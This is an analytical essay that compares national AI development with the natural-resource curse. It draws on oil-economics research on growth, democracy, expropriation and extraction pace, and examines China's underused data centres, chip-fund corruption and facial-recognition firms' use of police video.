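The modern debate about growth began in 1995, when Sachs and Warner reported that countries which depended more on resource exports in 1970 grew more slowly over the next two decades. That finding now looks much less certain. *Natural Resources and Economic Growth* (Havranek, Horvath and Zeynalov, 2016) combined 605 estimates from 43 studies. About 40% of studies found that resources harmed growth, 40% found no effect and 20% found a benefit. Studies with striking results may be more likely to be published. After allowing for this and for differences in method, Havranek and colleagues found only weak support for the claim that resources harm growth.

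*The Paradox of Plenty* (Dauvin and Guerreiro, 2017) used a larger set of 1,419 estimates from 69 studies and found a mild curse only in developing countries. The curse disappears where institutions are at their best, and resources may even help growth there. The two results are compatible, since a mild effect in some countries can easily be hidden in a worldwide average. Havranek and colleagues also found that one of the main reasons studies' results differ is whether they account for institutions.

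### A stronger effect on politics, mostly from oil

The evidence that resources affect politics is stronger, but most of it is about petroleum. In his 2015 review, Ross concludes that oil and gas wealth tends to keep authoritarian governments in power, to increase some kinds of corruption and to help start violent conflicts in poor and middle-income countries. Petroleum is the only resource that studies have consistently linked to less democracy and worse institutions. In *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, Ahmadov (2013) combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and found a negative association between oil and democracy that was too large to dismiss. The association varied a good deal between regions and between countries with different institutions.

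The effect also seems fairly recent. Between 1960 and 1979, according to Ross, authoritarian states with oil were as likely to become democracies as those without it. After 1979, states without oil were almost three times as likely to do so as states with it. He argues that this changed because most oil-rich developing countries nationalised their petroleum industries in the 1970s, so rents that had gone to foreign companies now went to the government.

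In 2011 Haber and Menaldo challenged the idea that oil makes countries less democratic. Using data from 1800 to 2006, they found that a country's level of democracy did not change with its oil income. They argued that oil states might be less democratic for other reasons. Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that this tested the wrong claim, because an autocrat who has had high oil income for decades may be very secure even if one good or bad year makes little difference to him. They also showed that Haber and Menaldo's results no longer held once they distinguished the years after 1980 from those before.

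Ross is describing a dispute he took part in, but he also cites a separate study by Wright and colleagues. They found that oil wealth hindered transitions to democracy between 1980 and 2007 but not between 1947 and 1979.

Smith and Waldner are unconvinced that there is a general curse. They point out that Latin America's oil producers have become democracies since the early 1980s, while those in the Middle East have stayed authoritarian. In their view, the evidence for a political curse comes largely from the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. They argue that including the small oil principalities there creates survivorship bias, the distortion caused by counting only the cases that lasted. After correcting for it, they find no evidence of a curse.

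Oil seems to do less damage to countries that were already democratic. In *Oil discoveries and democracy*, Masi and Ricciuti (2019) estimated how democratic each of a group of countries would have been without its largest oil discoveries. On average the countries ended up 8% less democratic than the estimate, but India and Colombia, which had both reached high levels of democracy beforehand, did not change significantly. In Guyana, which found oil much more recently, Swenson and Schmoll, in *Ballots over Barrels*, see ordinary "politics with resources" and not the transformation the theory predicts. The effect may also be reversible. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, a paper from the Center for Global Development, reports that democracy scores in 36 countries rose significantly after oil production peaked.

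The kind of industry also matters. A 2021 meta-analysis by Blair, Christensen and Rudkin, summarised in PoliSciData's *Resource Curse Revisited*, covered 46 natural experiments on commodity prices and armed conflict. It found no effect on average, but higher oil prices made conflict more likely, while higher prices for labour-intensive crops made it less likely, presumably because farm workers earned more. Data centres are more like oil wells than farms, since they cost a great deal and employ few people.

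Ownership may matter even more for AI policy. Ross reports that Luong and Weinthal studied five oil-rich countries of the former Soviet Union and concluded that oil weakened state institutions only where the government dominated the industry. That fits the timing of the political curse, which appeared after the nationalisations. Today's AI industry more closely resembles oil under private control, because companies receive most of the rents from chips and models. A government that took over those companies would move closer to the conditions in which oil did the most harm.

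### What a windfall did to Brazilian towns

Countries with and without oil differ in many ways, so researchers have looked for windfalls that arrive more or less by accident. *The Political Resource Curse* (Brollo, Nannicini and colleagues, 2012) studies one in Brazil, where the federal government gives towns more money once their population passes certain thresholds. A town just above a threshold is much like a town just below it, except that its mayor has more to spend. The researchers compared such towns using the results of federal audits of randomly chosen municipalities.

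A 10% increase in transfers raised the share of cases with corruption by 4.7 percentage points, or by 7.3 points if only severe violations are counted. The mayor's chance of re-election rose by 4 points. The share of rival candidates with a college degree fell by 2.7 points.

Brollo and colleagues explain these results by arguing that voters can see whether their town has a decent school but not how much the mayor has stolen. When the budget grows, a mayor can steal more and still build the school, so voters are less likely to suspect him. Consistent with this, voters in towns just above the thresholds punished exposed corruption less severely at the polls. But an earlier study by Litschig, using Brazilian data from the 1980s, found that larger transfers also led to more spending on schools and better literacy.

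The Brazilian case is more relevant to AI than most of the research on petrostates because it did not involve oil. It suggests that outside money can weaken oversight even in a democracy and when the extra amount is fairly small. A region or public agency that suddenly receives a large national AI budget could have the same problem, because the people it serves did not raise the money and may not know what the computers should cost.

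### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) expect AI to cause something much worse than the resource curse. They observe that governments build schools, roads and courts partly because productive citizens pay taxes. If AI could do nearly all work more cheaply than people, governments would collect their revenue from AI companies and the businesses that use them, and spending on citizens would no longer bring a return. Workers would also lose the power to bargain by withholding their labour. Oil runs out and still needs people to manage it, they argue, whereas AI could keep improving and could replace soldiers and officials too.

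Drago and Laine also write that the curse is taking hold when the revenue of other states starts to look like that of Norway or Saudi Arabia. Oil supplies about 30% of state revenue in Norway, which saves much of the money in a fund, and 75% in Saudi Arabia. By comparison, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the revenue of the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in 2022.

Suppose a typical rich state collects $100, including $11.50 from corporate tax, and none of it comes from AI. For AI to supply 30% of its revenue, the state would have to raise $43 from AI on top of the existing $100, almost four times what it collects in corporate tax. To reach Saudi Arabia's 75%, it would have to raise $300 from AI. If automation destroyed half of the state's existing revenue, it would need only $21 from AI to reach 30%, but that is still nearly twice today's corporate tax.

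No state appears to have AI revenue near this scale, not even Taiwan or the United States. The Gulf monarchies already have the politics of rentier states, but oil, not AI, supports them.

Even if AI profits grow enormously, the money may not reach the treasury. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, note that multinational technology companies can shift their profits to countries with low taxes. Since taxes on labour are the largest source of government revenue, a state whose workers lost their jobs to foreign AI could run out of money. Irwin and colleagues want governments to consider a tax on the use of AI, collected where the customers are. Such a tax would have an advantage over an oil rent, because the country's own people would pay it and might ask how the money was spent.

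Rents also don't always lead a government to neglect its people. Irwin and colleagues write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in "abject poverty", but Drago and Laine quote figures from the political scientists Eibl and Hertog that show this is wrong about Oman. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource rents per person, slightly above $8,000 a year between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under a single ruler since the 1970s. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109.

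Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to how much each ruler feared for his position, since a threatened ruler has reason to buy support with welfare. Drago and Laine reply that such a ruler could withdraw the welfare once the danger had passed, and that AI surveillance and cheap drones might remove the danger altogether. That is possible, but their prediction then depends on how AI changes policing as well as on where the state's revenue comes from.

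The scenario in *The Intelligence Curse* also requires AI that can do every job while remaining under its owners' control. A reader on the online forum LessWrong found this combination implausible, arguing that AI able to run the whole economy would already be dangerous and would keep getting more capable. If so, the AI itself might be a more urgent problem for citizens than a government that no longer needs their taxes.

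The intelligence curse can't explain why any government is rushing AI development today, since none of them has the revenue from AI yet. A government might still rush because it hopes for that revenue, much as some have spent oil money before the oil was flowing. But it would still need its taxpayers in the meantime, and they could vote it out if the money never came.

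## Do states that claim their resources extract them faster?

States that claim their resources sometimes extract them faster, but much of the hurry comes from private companies that fear losing theirs. Researchers who study oil have found both haste and delay when governments claim it or seem likely to, mostly because the researchers looked at different owners and different stages of the work. For example, a company may empty an old well faster and cancel a new one in the same year.

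### When governments take over

An oil company has the most bargaining power before it invests. The government needs its money and engineers, so it offers low taxes and a long contract. Once the company has built a platform, it cannot take it away, and the government can demand better terms. Political scientists call this the obsolescing bargain, because the original deal starts to go out of date as soon as the company has invested.

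*Investing, Producing and Paying Taxes Under Weak Property Rights* (Toews and Troya-Martinez, 2022) gives the example of Sakhalin-II, a huge liquefied gas project in Russia. In December 2006, as oil prices climbed, the Russian government was about to force Shell to hand over its controlling stake. The government cited environmental reasons, but most observers thought it was taking a bigger share of a project that Shell had already paid for.

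*Determinants of Expropriation in the Oil Sector*, by Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin, finds that between 1960 and 2002 governments were more likely to nationalise when oil prices were high and political institutions were weak. In the paper's model, takeovers are inefficient but happen anyway because the government cannot commit to leaving the industry alone and the company cannot commit to paying high taxes. Because takeovers tend to happen when prices are high, and high prices give every owner a reason to pump more, it is harder to tell how a takeover affects the pace of extraction.

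### Pumping before the deadline in Venezuela

The best-documented case of haste is Venezuela, which Çakır Melek (2014) examined in *Productivity, Nationalization, and the Role of "News"*. Under a 1943 law, foreign oil companies split their profits equally with the government and could plan far ahead, and the industry grew for fifteen years. In 1958 the government raised its share to 65% by decree and announced that it would grant no more concessions. By the early 1970s it was taking about 90%. Under a 1971 law, the companies' equipment would pass to the nation when their concessions expired, and at the end of 1975 the state took over the whole industry.

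The companies had plenty of warning. Between 1958 and 1961 they cut their capital spending by more than 70%. They drilled 73 wells in search of new fields in 1959, but only one in 1970. Yet they kept raising production until 1970, and from the early 1960s they pumped more oil each year than they added to the country's reserves.

Çakır Melek explains this with an example. A company has 100 barrels in the ground and would normally pump ten a year for ten years. If it learns that it will lose the field in two years, any oil left after that is worthless to the company, so it pumps more than ten barrels in each of the two remaining years. She adds that such fears may be self-fulfilling, because a government that sees foreigners emptying its fields may feel looted and nationalise sooner.

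The rush to extract Venezuela's oil ended after the takeover. By 1985 production had fallen to 45% of its 1970 level and output per worker to 28%. OPEC's production limits can't explain the fall in the 1970s, because OPEC's total output rose by more than 14% in that decade. The state company tried to expand, raising exploration spending more than sixteenfold between 1975 and 1982. Çakır Melek puts much of the blame on the loss of foreign specialists, who had held the most important technical and managerial jobs. Saudi Arabia also took over its oil industry in the 1970s but kept foreigners as almost half of the workforce, and its production rose by 167% between 1970 and 1980, while Venezuela's fell by more than 40%. Saudi Arabia's oil fields were very different, however, so staffing may account for only part of the gap.

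She found that output per worker, relative to the US oil industry, fell in all four countries for which she had data. Between the five years before expropriation and the five years after, it fell by about 30% in Algeria, 34% in Venezuela, 53% in Peru and 60% in Colombia. These figures somewhat overstate the damage. State companies hired a lot of people, which lowers output per worker even if production holds up, and American productivity was rising fast in the 1980s, when Peru expropriated.

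In Çakır Melek's model of Venezuela's oil industry, nationalisation with years of warning reduces long-run profits by 65%, compared with 57% for a sudden nationalisation. The warning period does lasting harm because companies stop looking for oil and their experts leave.

### Why the same fear stops new wells

Bohn and Deacon (1997), in *Ownership Risk, Investment, and the Use of Natural Resources*, worked out how insecure ownership can have opposite effects. By insecure ownership they mean any chance that an investor will lose her earnings, whether to a government, a thief or an unreliable court. If π is the chance of losing everything within a year and r the interest rate, a dollar that she expects to earn next year is worth only

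(1 − π) / (1 + r)

dollars to her today. With interest at 5% and a 10% chance of loss, that is 86 cents. She will behave as if the interest rate were 16.7%.

The risk of losing her oil can lead an owner to pump faster from existing wells but drill fewer new ones. Under Hotelling's rule, if she can make $50 on a barrel today and interest is 5%, she will leave it in the ground only if she expects to make more than $52.50 next year. If she also faces a 10% chance each year of losing the oil, she needs to expect more than $58.33, so she is more likely to pump now. The same risk lowers the value of a new well that would cost $100 million and earn $20 million a year for ten years. Those earnings are worth $154 million today without the risk but only $94 million with it, which is less than the cost of drilling.

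Over a longer period, the effect on drilling should matter more for oil, because wells run dry and pumps wear out. Clearing a forest takes little more than labour, so the fear of loss discourages hardly any investment, and people who may lose their trees will cut them down.

Bohn and Deacon tested this with an index of how secure ownership was in each country, based on its type of government and how often it had revolutions, assassinations and changes of constitution. They weighted each factor by how strongly it was associated with investment in the economy as a whole. Where ownership was more secure by one standard deviation (a typical difference between countries), companies drilled 46% more wells and extracted 25% more of their known reserves each year. Forest loss, by contrast, was greater where ownership was less secure. Among 71 countries between 1980 and 1985, a difference of one standard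 deviation in security was associated with about half of the average change in forest cover.

These are mainly comparisons between countries, and secure countries differ from insecure ones in many other ways. When the two economists compared each country only with itself over time, the index no longer had a significant effect on oil extraction, probably because it changes so little from year to year. They also estimated the effect separately for 25 countries and found it significant in only seven. Iran, Iraq and Oman extracted faster when the risk rose, while the other four extracted more slowly. Those three were also very insecure on average, and their index changed a lot, so short-run fears may have dominated in those countries.

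The kind of threat may also matter. Democracies extracted oil relatively fast, but so did countries with frequent assassinations and guerrilla warfare. Bohn and Deacon suggest that a country's type of government indicates how safe its pumps and pipelines are, while violent events are a sign that somebody may soon seize the oil itself. Fear of losing equipment would discourage owners from buying it, which slows extraction, but owners who expect to lose the oil would have a reason to sell it quickly. Bohn and Deacon acknowledge that other explanations are possible.

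### Starting small

Oil companies invest in badly governed countries despite the apparent risk of new wells. *The Geoeconomics of Contract Enforcement*, a draft paper by Paltseva, Toews and Troya-Martinez (2026), suggests that they do so by starting small.

For much of the twentieth century, American, British and French oil companies could count on their home governments to use force on their behalf. In 1953, the American and British secret services backed a coup against Iran's prime minister after the country nationalised its oil. This protection weakened in the late 1960s. The three countries' military interventions fell from about 2.4 a year to one after 1967, and expropriations worldwide rose from around 15 a year to 40.

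Paltseva and colleagues used data on 7,450 oil and gas fields to see how the companies responded. They counted the years each field took to produce two thirds of its first 35 years' output. After the protection weakened, American, British and French companies took two to four years longer to reach that point in countries with weak institutions than in countries with strong ones. Companies based elsewhere, which had never had the same protection, had already been slow before 1967 and showed no clear change. In the strictest comparison, which uses these other companies as a control group, the delay was about two years.

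The theory behind this is that a government will leave a company alone as long as it has more to gain from future taxes than from seizing the field today. In simplified form, it keeps its promise if

δV ≥ (1 − e)(R − T)

where V is the value of the payments it expects from next year on, δ reduces that value because the money comes later, e is the chance that a court or a foreign army will enforce the contract, R is this year's revenue and T is this year's tax. Take a field that earns $100 million this year and pays no tax yet. If the chance of enforcement is 80%, the promise of future taxes worth $20 million today is enough to protect the company. If there is no chance of enforcement, the promise has to be worth $100 million. The company can make seizure less tempting by keeping the field small at first, and make waiting more attractive by letting both production and taxes grow.

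Paltseva and colleagues estimate that the delays cost each host country over $1 billion a year in revenue, but that the government's share of the rents rose by about 20 percentage points, which more than made up for the loss. Toews and Troya-Martinez point out that even at the height of the expropriations, between 1960 and 1976, governments in developing countries took over less than 5% of foreign-owned firms. They think starting small is part of the reason.

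Companies in a similar position in Venezuela pumped faster, but their fields were already running. After 1958 they could also see that their concessions would end whatever they did, so they had nothing left to bargain for. A company with a new field has a reason to hold back because it can still offer the government future production.

### What state oil companies do

Private companies were behind both the hurry and the delay described so far. In *The Long Road to First Oil*, Mihalyi (2020) tracked 26,961 oil and gas fields discovered since 1950 to find out how fast states develop oil they own. About a quarter of the fields have not yet reached production, and the rest took seven years on average.

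Comparing fields around the world, he found that a field wholly owned by its country's national oil company was about 11% less likely to start producing in any given year than a similar field in which that company had no share. When he compared fields within the same country, however, the state company's fields were about 7% more likely to start. Both can be true if, for example, private companies in one country take five years to start production, while in another country with worse roads and courts they take fifteen and the state company takes thirteen. The state company is then slow in a worldwide comparison but faster than the private companies in its own country. When national oil companies invested abroad, where they had no such home advantage, they were slower than other companies.

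Mihalyi also found that undeveloped oil fields were more likely to start production after a country founded a national oil company. A typical field's chance of starting in any given year rose from 6.4% by about 1.4 percentage points, or roughly a fifth. If those chances stayed constant, half of a country's undeveloped fields would be producing after about eight and a half years instead of ten and a half.

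Mihalyi suggests that state companies may be faster because they are better at getting past bureaucratic obstacles or more willing to take financial risks. A government that wants its oil quickly can also give orders to its own company, but it can hardly force a foreign one to open a field that the company considers a bad investment. Some governments may accept lasting damage for the sake of speed, such as wells that lose pressure because the company pumps them too hard. Mihalyi cites the political scientist Paasha Mahdavi, who found that leaders with short time horizons are more likely to let a state company run the fields.

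This evidence does not prove that national oil companies cause the speed. In many of Mihalyi's estimates, fields were unusually slow to start in the decades before nationalisation, so governments may have founded the companies out of frustration, just when the pace was about to improve anyway. A wish for energy independence might also lead a government both to found a company and to hurry. This second possibility would only slightly weaken the case that resource framing leads to haste, because that wish is close to what the framing means.

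The finding is compatible with the decline in Venezuela, because a state company can open fields early and then run them badly. Mihalyi measured when fields opened, while Çakır Melek measured how much the industry produced.

Governments that control their oil can also use that control to slow extraction. According to Çakır Melek, Saudi Arabia, Libya and Kuwait made the largest percentage cuts in production among OPEC members between 1979 and 1985, while Indonesia, Nigeria and Venezuela were among the least willing to cut. All six had claimed their oil for the nation, so differences in how much they needed the money and how long their reserves would last probably mattered more than the claim itself.

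### Spending before the oil flows

After a big discovery, people expect to be rich soon, and the government may borrow and spend as if the money had already arrived, long before it can speed up extraction. Growth then falls short of expectations. Cust and Mihalyi called this problem the "presource curse" in 2017.

Mihalyi found that giant oil fields that reached production did so more than ten years after discovery on average, while many economists have assumed five. Some of the borrowing and conflict that earlier researchers attributed to oil production may therefore have happened before production began. Uganda began finding large amounts of oil in 2006 and at first hoped to produce it by 2009, but talks over taxes and pipeline routes stalled. By 2021, the government was aiming for 2024.

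Even Norway spent its oil money early. Ole Gunnar Austvik, in a chapter of *Norway and the European Community* (Nelsen, 1993), describes how the government borrowed abroad between 1975 and 1978 to keep up demand and subsidise old industries, expecting oil money to pay for it later. The money did come, but the spending pushed up prices, which made it hard for Norwegian firms to compete, and it kept alive industries that were losing their markets anyway.

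A government that has already spent revenue it expects to receive later cannot easily afford a delay, so early spending may become a reason to rush. The same could happen to a government that borrows for data centres based on forecasts about AI.

### Norway's moderate pace

Norway claimed its oil and meant to extract it slowly. In 1972 its parliament founded a state oil company, Statoil, and unanimously adopted ten principles for oil policy, including national control of all operations. To keep exploration at a moderate pace, Norway opened the seabed gradually and offered only a few areas in each licensing round, according to Offshore Norge's *Norway's petroleum history*.

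In 1974 Norwegian politicians defined the moderate pace as 50 to 90 million tonnes of oil equivalent a year (oil and gas combined, measured by energy content). The Labour finance minister proposed the upper figure and the opposition backed the lower one, as the Norwegian Petroleum Museum recounts in *Political management of Norway's oil sector*. By 1991, according to Austvik's chapter, Norway was producing about 115 million tonnes a year, more than a quarter above the upper figure. At its peak in 2004, production was roughly two and a half times the upper figure.

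In 1974 the finance ministry expected output to reach about 89 million tonnes in 1981–82 and then decline as the known fields ran down, so even the upper figure of the promised range would not have required anyone to hold back. Production grew more slowly than expected and was still only about 50 million tonnes in 1980. The limit would have started to restrict production in the late 1980s, once companies had found more oil and wanted to sell it.

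By then the government was trying to limit investment instead. A commission appointed in 1982 to study the pace of development had recommended a steady 25 billion kroner a year, and in 1987 the government proposed a queue in which some new fields would have to wait their turn. Shell and its partners had just applied to develop the Draugen field. They lobbied the parliamentary energy committee and formed alliances with politicians from the coastal region that would get the jobs, and Draugen escaped the queue. The queue delayed only one field, Brage, and only slightly. By 1992 investment was more than twice the target.

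The state's own interests were also mixed. The ministry recommended raising Draugen's planned output from 90,000 barrels a day to 110,000. The state stood to gain from the increase because the rules of the time let it take a larger share of any field planned to produce more than 100,000. This time the companies lobbied for the lower figure, and they won again.

From 1987 to 1990, Norway held oil output 7.5% below capacity to help OPEC support the price after a crash, not to make the oil last. Kvadsheim, in *Production restrictions*, a history of one of the fields involved, writes that some of the cuts may have existed only on paper.

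In 1994 a Norwegian government white paper concluded that the pace of development depended on conditions outside the government's control, and that licensing was the best way to influence it. Norway had strong institutions, cross-party support for going slowly and full legal control of its oil, but it still couldn't keep to the limit it had set. It had more success in deciding which areas to open, probably because nobody had yet found oil there or promised jobs to the local town. If this pattern is general, a government that wants slower AI development should set its conditions before companies build, because afterwards it will have to argue with the companies, the regions and perhaps its own finance ministry.

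### Speed without recklessness

Democracies develop their oil much faster than autocracies. In Mihalyi's data, the average field had gone undeveloped for 8.1 years in democracies and 15.5 in autocracies, counting fields that were still undeveloped in 2020. A giant offshore gas field discovered in the 1990s had a 27% chance of remaining undeveloped after twenty years in a democracy and a 55% chance in an autocracy.

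Most of the time between discovery and production goes on test drilling, feasibility studies, negotiations, environmental assessments and permits. For fields that reached production, the period before approval took 5.5 years on average and construction only 1.5. The more democratic countries were faster before approval but had no clear advantage during construction. Mihalyi attributes their speed to being better able to attract investment and manage complicated projects. His data show when a government approved a field but not how carefully it reviewed the project, so he can't rule out that lax checks explain some of the speed.

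Norway shows that a country can move fast in general and still stop for a particular danger. The government postponed drilling in its northern waters by a year because there were no adequate emergency plans. After a North Sea well blew out in April 1977 and spilled oil for eight days, the government postponed the northern drilling by another two years. Meanwhile, production further south kept growing. Norway's caution was not enough to prevent a disaster in 1980, when a floating hotel for oil workers capsized and killed 123 people. Norway then tightened its safety rules.

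By the definition of rushing used here, the northern delay is better evidence of care than any figure for total output. Likewise, the decline in Venezuelan exploration is better evidence of rushing than the rise in production, because the companies were giving up future oil they would have looked for if they had felt secure.

### What insecure control might do to AI

If AI follows the pattern Bohn and Deacon found, insecure control should slow data centre construction and speed up data collection. This is only a hypothesis, but the difference in costs supports it. A data centre is expensive and can't be moved, so a company that fears a takeover, a special tax or an order to reserve capacity for local firms will build elsewhere or start with a small site and expand it as trust grows. Collecting data, like cutting down trees, needs little new investment. A company that expects a new law to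 close off a set of records can copy them within weeks on computers it already has.

Long notice periods could therefore be a problem for data too. The three years' notice in India's 2019 draft policy would have given online retailers plenty of time to copy data abroad, and a strong reason to collect it first and sort out consent and quality later.

Fear of seizure should deter investment in data centres less than in oil wells, because investors have to earn back the cost of chips quickly anyway. In the earlier example, a 10% yearly risk of loss reduced the value of a well with ten years of earnings by 39%. For chips that earn evenly over five years, the reduction would be about a quarter. A government also has less to gain from seizing data centres. Within a few years it would need new chips from the same foreign suppliers, who might refuse to sell, and it might lose the engineers who ran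 the site, as Venezuela did. An oil company's bargaining power fades once it has built the platform, whereas a data centre company regains some of its power each time the chips need replacing.

A state that owns an AI company may behave differently from a private company that fears the state. Going by Mihalyi's results, a national AI company might get permits and electricity faster than its private rivals at home, particularly under leaders who don't expect to be in office for long.

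Researchers could test the prediction about data by measuring how much companies collect after a data law is announced and before it takes effect. For data centres, they could compare the number and size of new projects in a country that has just claimed new powers over compute with those in a neighbour that has similar electricity prices but no new powers. If construction slows in the first country while data collection jumps, a single measure of "AI development" would hide both effects.

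## Who captures the gains from national AI resources?

Companies have a reason to court the officials who decide on data-centre subsidies, access to police video and permission to export chips. It is easier to find out who gained from these decisions than whether political favour was the reason, since a company may win a contract because it is the best at the job. A case counts here as documented if the facts appear in court records, government records or company filings, alleged if it rests on what people have told reporters, and inferred if the record shows a favour and a benefit but nothing that connects them.

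### China's half-empty data centres

China's boom in AI data centres began in 2022, when Beijing launched "Eastern Data, Western Computing", a plan to build them in western provinces with cheap power to serve coastal cities. In a report carried by Malay Mail (2025), Reuters counted 24.7 billion yuan (about $3.4 billion) of state spending on such centres in 2024, ten times as much as in 2023. Four sources told Reuters that the centres were using only 20 to 30% of their capacity.

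A project manager at a server company said that investors and local governments had built data centres without checking demand, because they expected the government and state-owned firms to buy the computing time. AIwire (2025), summarising an MIT Technology Review investigation, adds that many of the builders knew little about AI and wanted subsidies, cheap electricity or state loans.

Local officials had their own reasons to build data centres. Huxiu's *全国500座智算中心* (2026), a column on a Chinese business site, explains that Beijing wanted the country to be self-sufficient in computing power, which is hard for a mayor to demonstrate. A mayor can more easily point to a data centre's investment figure, number of racks and opening ceremony. Superiors judge officials on such figures, while the companies that might rent the chips care about reliability and price. The column argues that the racks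 are empty because officials carried out the policy too well. Provinces also competed through subsidies, cheap rents and tax breaks. According to The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough*, Shaanxi built 22 large data centres in the hope of becoming a hub, though Beijing had not chosen it as one.

The builders' motives are only alleged, but the overbuilding is documented, and there is unusually good evidence of haste because Beijing's actions show that it wanted fewer data centres. President Xi publicly asked local officials whether every province really had to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. In 2025 the state planner tightened its checks on new projects and barred local governments from taking part in small ones. It also planned to require builders to show a purchase agreement for the computing power. Interested parties had made the country build sooner than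 its central government wanted, which fits the definition of rushed development.

The restrictions did not end the boom. Chen (2026) reports in *Backlash vs boom* that in July 2026 the authorities in Shatian, a small coastal town, announced a 100-billion-yuan computing park on a barren island. Official figures in CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) put China's AI computing capacity at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a quadrillion calculations a second). Huxiu gives a figure of 2.45 million for June 2026. If both figures cover the same kinds of machine, capacity grew by more than half in six months.

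Local government finance companies that were already deep in debt bear much of the cost. In Guizhou, one of the first provinces to invest in data centres, residents have better jobs and infrastructure, but researchers see only limited economic benefits, according to The Straits Times' *China’s AI ambitions hum in Guizhou’s hills* (2026). Suppliers gained more reliably because they were paid whether or not anybody used the machines.

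### How much is really idle

Estimates of idle capacity vary partly because people measure different things. Guancha's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题，但比它更危险的事正在发生* (2026) criticises a widely repeated estimate, cited by JPMorgan, that up to 80% of China's data centres may be idle. The estimate mixes AI centres with ordinary ones that host websites and company records. "Utilisation" can mean the share of racks that contain equipment, the share of equipment that is switched on, how hard the chips work, how much of that work advances a model's training, or how much capacity brings in paid orders.

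Guancha describes a centre in a western city, designed for about 1,000 chips, that had filled less than half of its racks and used less than 30% of its installed servers' capacity. It therefore delivered less than 15% of its planned capacity. A busy centre can also look idle when its use is measured as a share of its chips' theoretical computing power. A cluster does well if it turns 40 to 50% of that power into useful training, according to CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), a study by a think tank under China's industry ministry.

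Counting hours avoids that problem. According to CAICT figures quoted by Huxiu, customers used 1.4 billion of the 3.8 billion chip-hours available in 2025, or about 37%. This is higher than the estimates Reuters heard, but it still means most of the capacity was idle. Use also varies widely between centres. CAICT says that those led by local governments and state platforms have the most room for improvement, but it also reports that a public centre in Ningbo has been more than 80% full since it opened in 2023.

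China's leading AI companies cannot get enough computing power. Alibaba's chief executive says that hardly a chip in its cloud is idle. Huxiu estimates that the country's main chipmaker, SMIC, can produce about 2.6 million AI chips in 2026, while demand for Chinese AI chips is at least 4.2 million. Liang (2026) explains in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* that older and weaker chips, by contrast, sit unused because of incompatible software and poor scheduling. A manager at a Shanghai network company says in Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* that training needs large clusters while everyday use needs small ones, and that places with cheap power often lack customers.

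Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, dispute that China's data centres are simply empty. They track more than 1,000 facilities and find that companies are building and filling AI centres very fast, although vacancy across the industry is high. They sell the underlying data, but their findings fit the reports of a shortage at the top end of the market.

The local boom therefore sped up construction but probably did much less to speed up AI. Empty data centers cannot train models, and local money could not buy the advanced chips that SMIC could not make and Washington would not let Nvidia sell. If all of the 24.7 billion yuan spent in 2024 went on equipment with a five-year life, leaving 70% of it idle would waste about 3.5 billion yuan a year. The real waste should be lower, because some of the money went on buildings, which last longer.

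Public centres may still have helped the leading companies. Ma (2026), in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China’s Renewables Excess Capacity?*, cites an estimate that the top US cloud companies spent about eight times as much on AI infrastructure as the four largest Chinese ones. He suggests that the Chinese firms may have spent less because they rely on state-backed centres as much as on their own. If so, part of the public spending did speed up AI.

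### Theft in the chip industry

The best-documented abuse in China's drive for AI resources was theft. In 2014 China founded the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, to build up its chip industry. The fund later became the centre of an anti-corruption campaign. South China Morning Post's *Another heavyweight involved in China’s chip independence drive comes under official investigation* reports that Ding Wenwu, who had led the fund since it was founded, came under investigation, which is not a finding of guilt.

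The campaign also reached Zhao Weiguo, the former chairman of the chipmaker Tsinghua Unigroup. In May 2025 a court in Jilin province gave him a suspended death sentence for corruption and embezzlement, according to Caixin Global's *China Sentences Former Chip Magnate to Death With Reprieve for Corruption* (2025). The court found that he conspired with an associate between 2018 and 2021 to let the associate's company buy property cheaply (Cui, 2025, *Chip-making company head sentenced to death for embezzlement*). He also cost the state more than 890 million yuan (about $124 million) by buying services from an accomplice's company far above the market price, according to a news report on Space War.

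The same report notes that some people see Xi's anti-corruption drive as a way to remove political rivals, so a conviction in a Chinese court deserves some caution. Even if accurate, these findings concern procurement and property. They don't suggest that Zhao skipped tests or shortened a schedule, and his accomplices would have profited just as much from a slow project. The corruption was wasteful and, if anything, delayed the chips that the state wanted.

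### Selling access to public data

For years, Chinese cities raised much of their money by selling the right to build on public land. When land sales fell, some officials hoped data could take their place. In November 2023 the city of Hengyang, in Hunan province, offered a franchise to run its government data and "smart city" services at a starting price of 1.8 billion yuan. It suspended the sale within days, and nobody captured a rent because the sale did not go through.

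National rules that took effect in March 2025 require local governments to choose the operators of public data through fair competition and normally limit the contracts to five years. CAICT's *数据要素发展报告* (2025) describes the wider aim as a market in which data is available, circulates, gets used well and stays secure. A city that badly needs cash is likely to care most about making data available.

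Selling data rights could cause more haste than building data centres does. It could also do more lasting harm, because a city can't take back records once they have been copied. The risk is greatest if the city wants a large upfront payment, because the buyer will hurry to use the data before the contract ends, much as the oil companies in Venezuela hurried to pump. So far this is an inference from the incentives.

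### What companies gained from police video

There is better evidence on what companies gain from a state's data than on what cities earn by selling it. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) studies Chinese facial-recognition companies that won contracts with public security agencies. These companies can use the agencies' surveillance video to train their software. Some agencies had many cameras and others had few, so the researchers could compare contracts that gave companies a lot of data with contracts that gave them little.

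Companies that won a contract with a camera-rich agency went on to develop substantially more commercial software than those that won one with a camera-poor agency. Both groups received government money, so the difference suggests that the data itself helped. The state gave selected companies a privilege, but they used it to make new products, which doesn't fit a simple story of rent-seeking.

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the same three economists and Kao studied why the agencies were buying. Local governments bought more facial recognition after unrest, and the purchases made later unrest less likely. The companies that won the contracts later developed more software for both government and private customers and were more likely to export, with no detectable harm to other AI companies. Here the demand for speed came from officials who feared protests, and they would have feared them whether or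 not they thought of data as a national resource.

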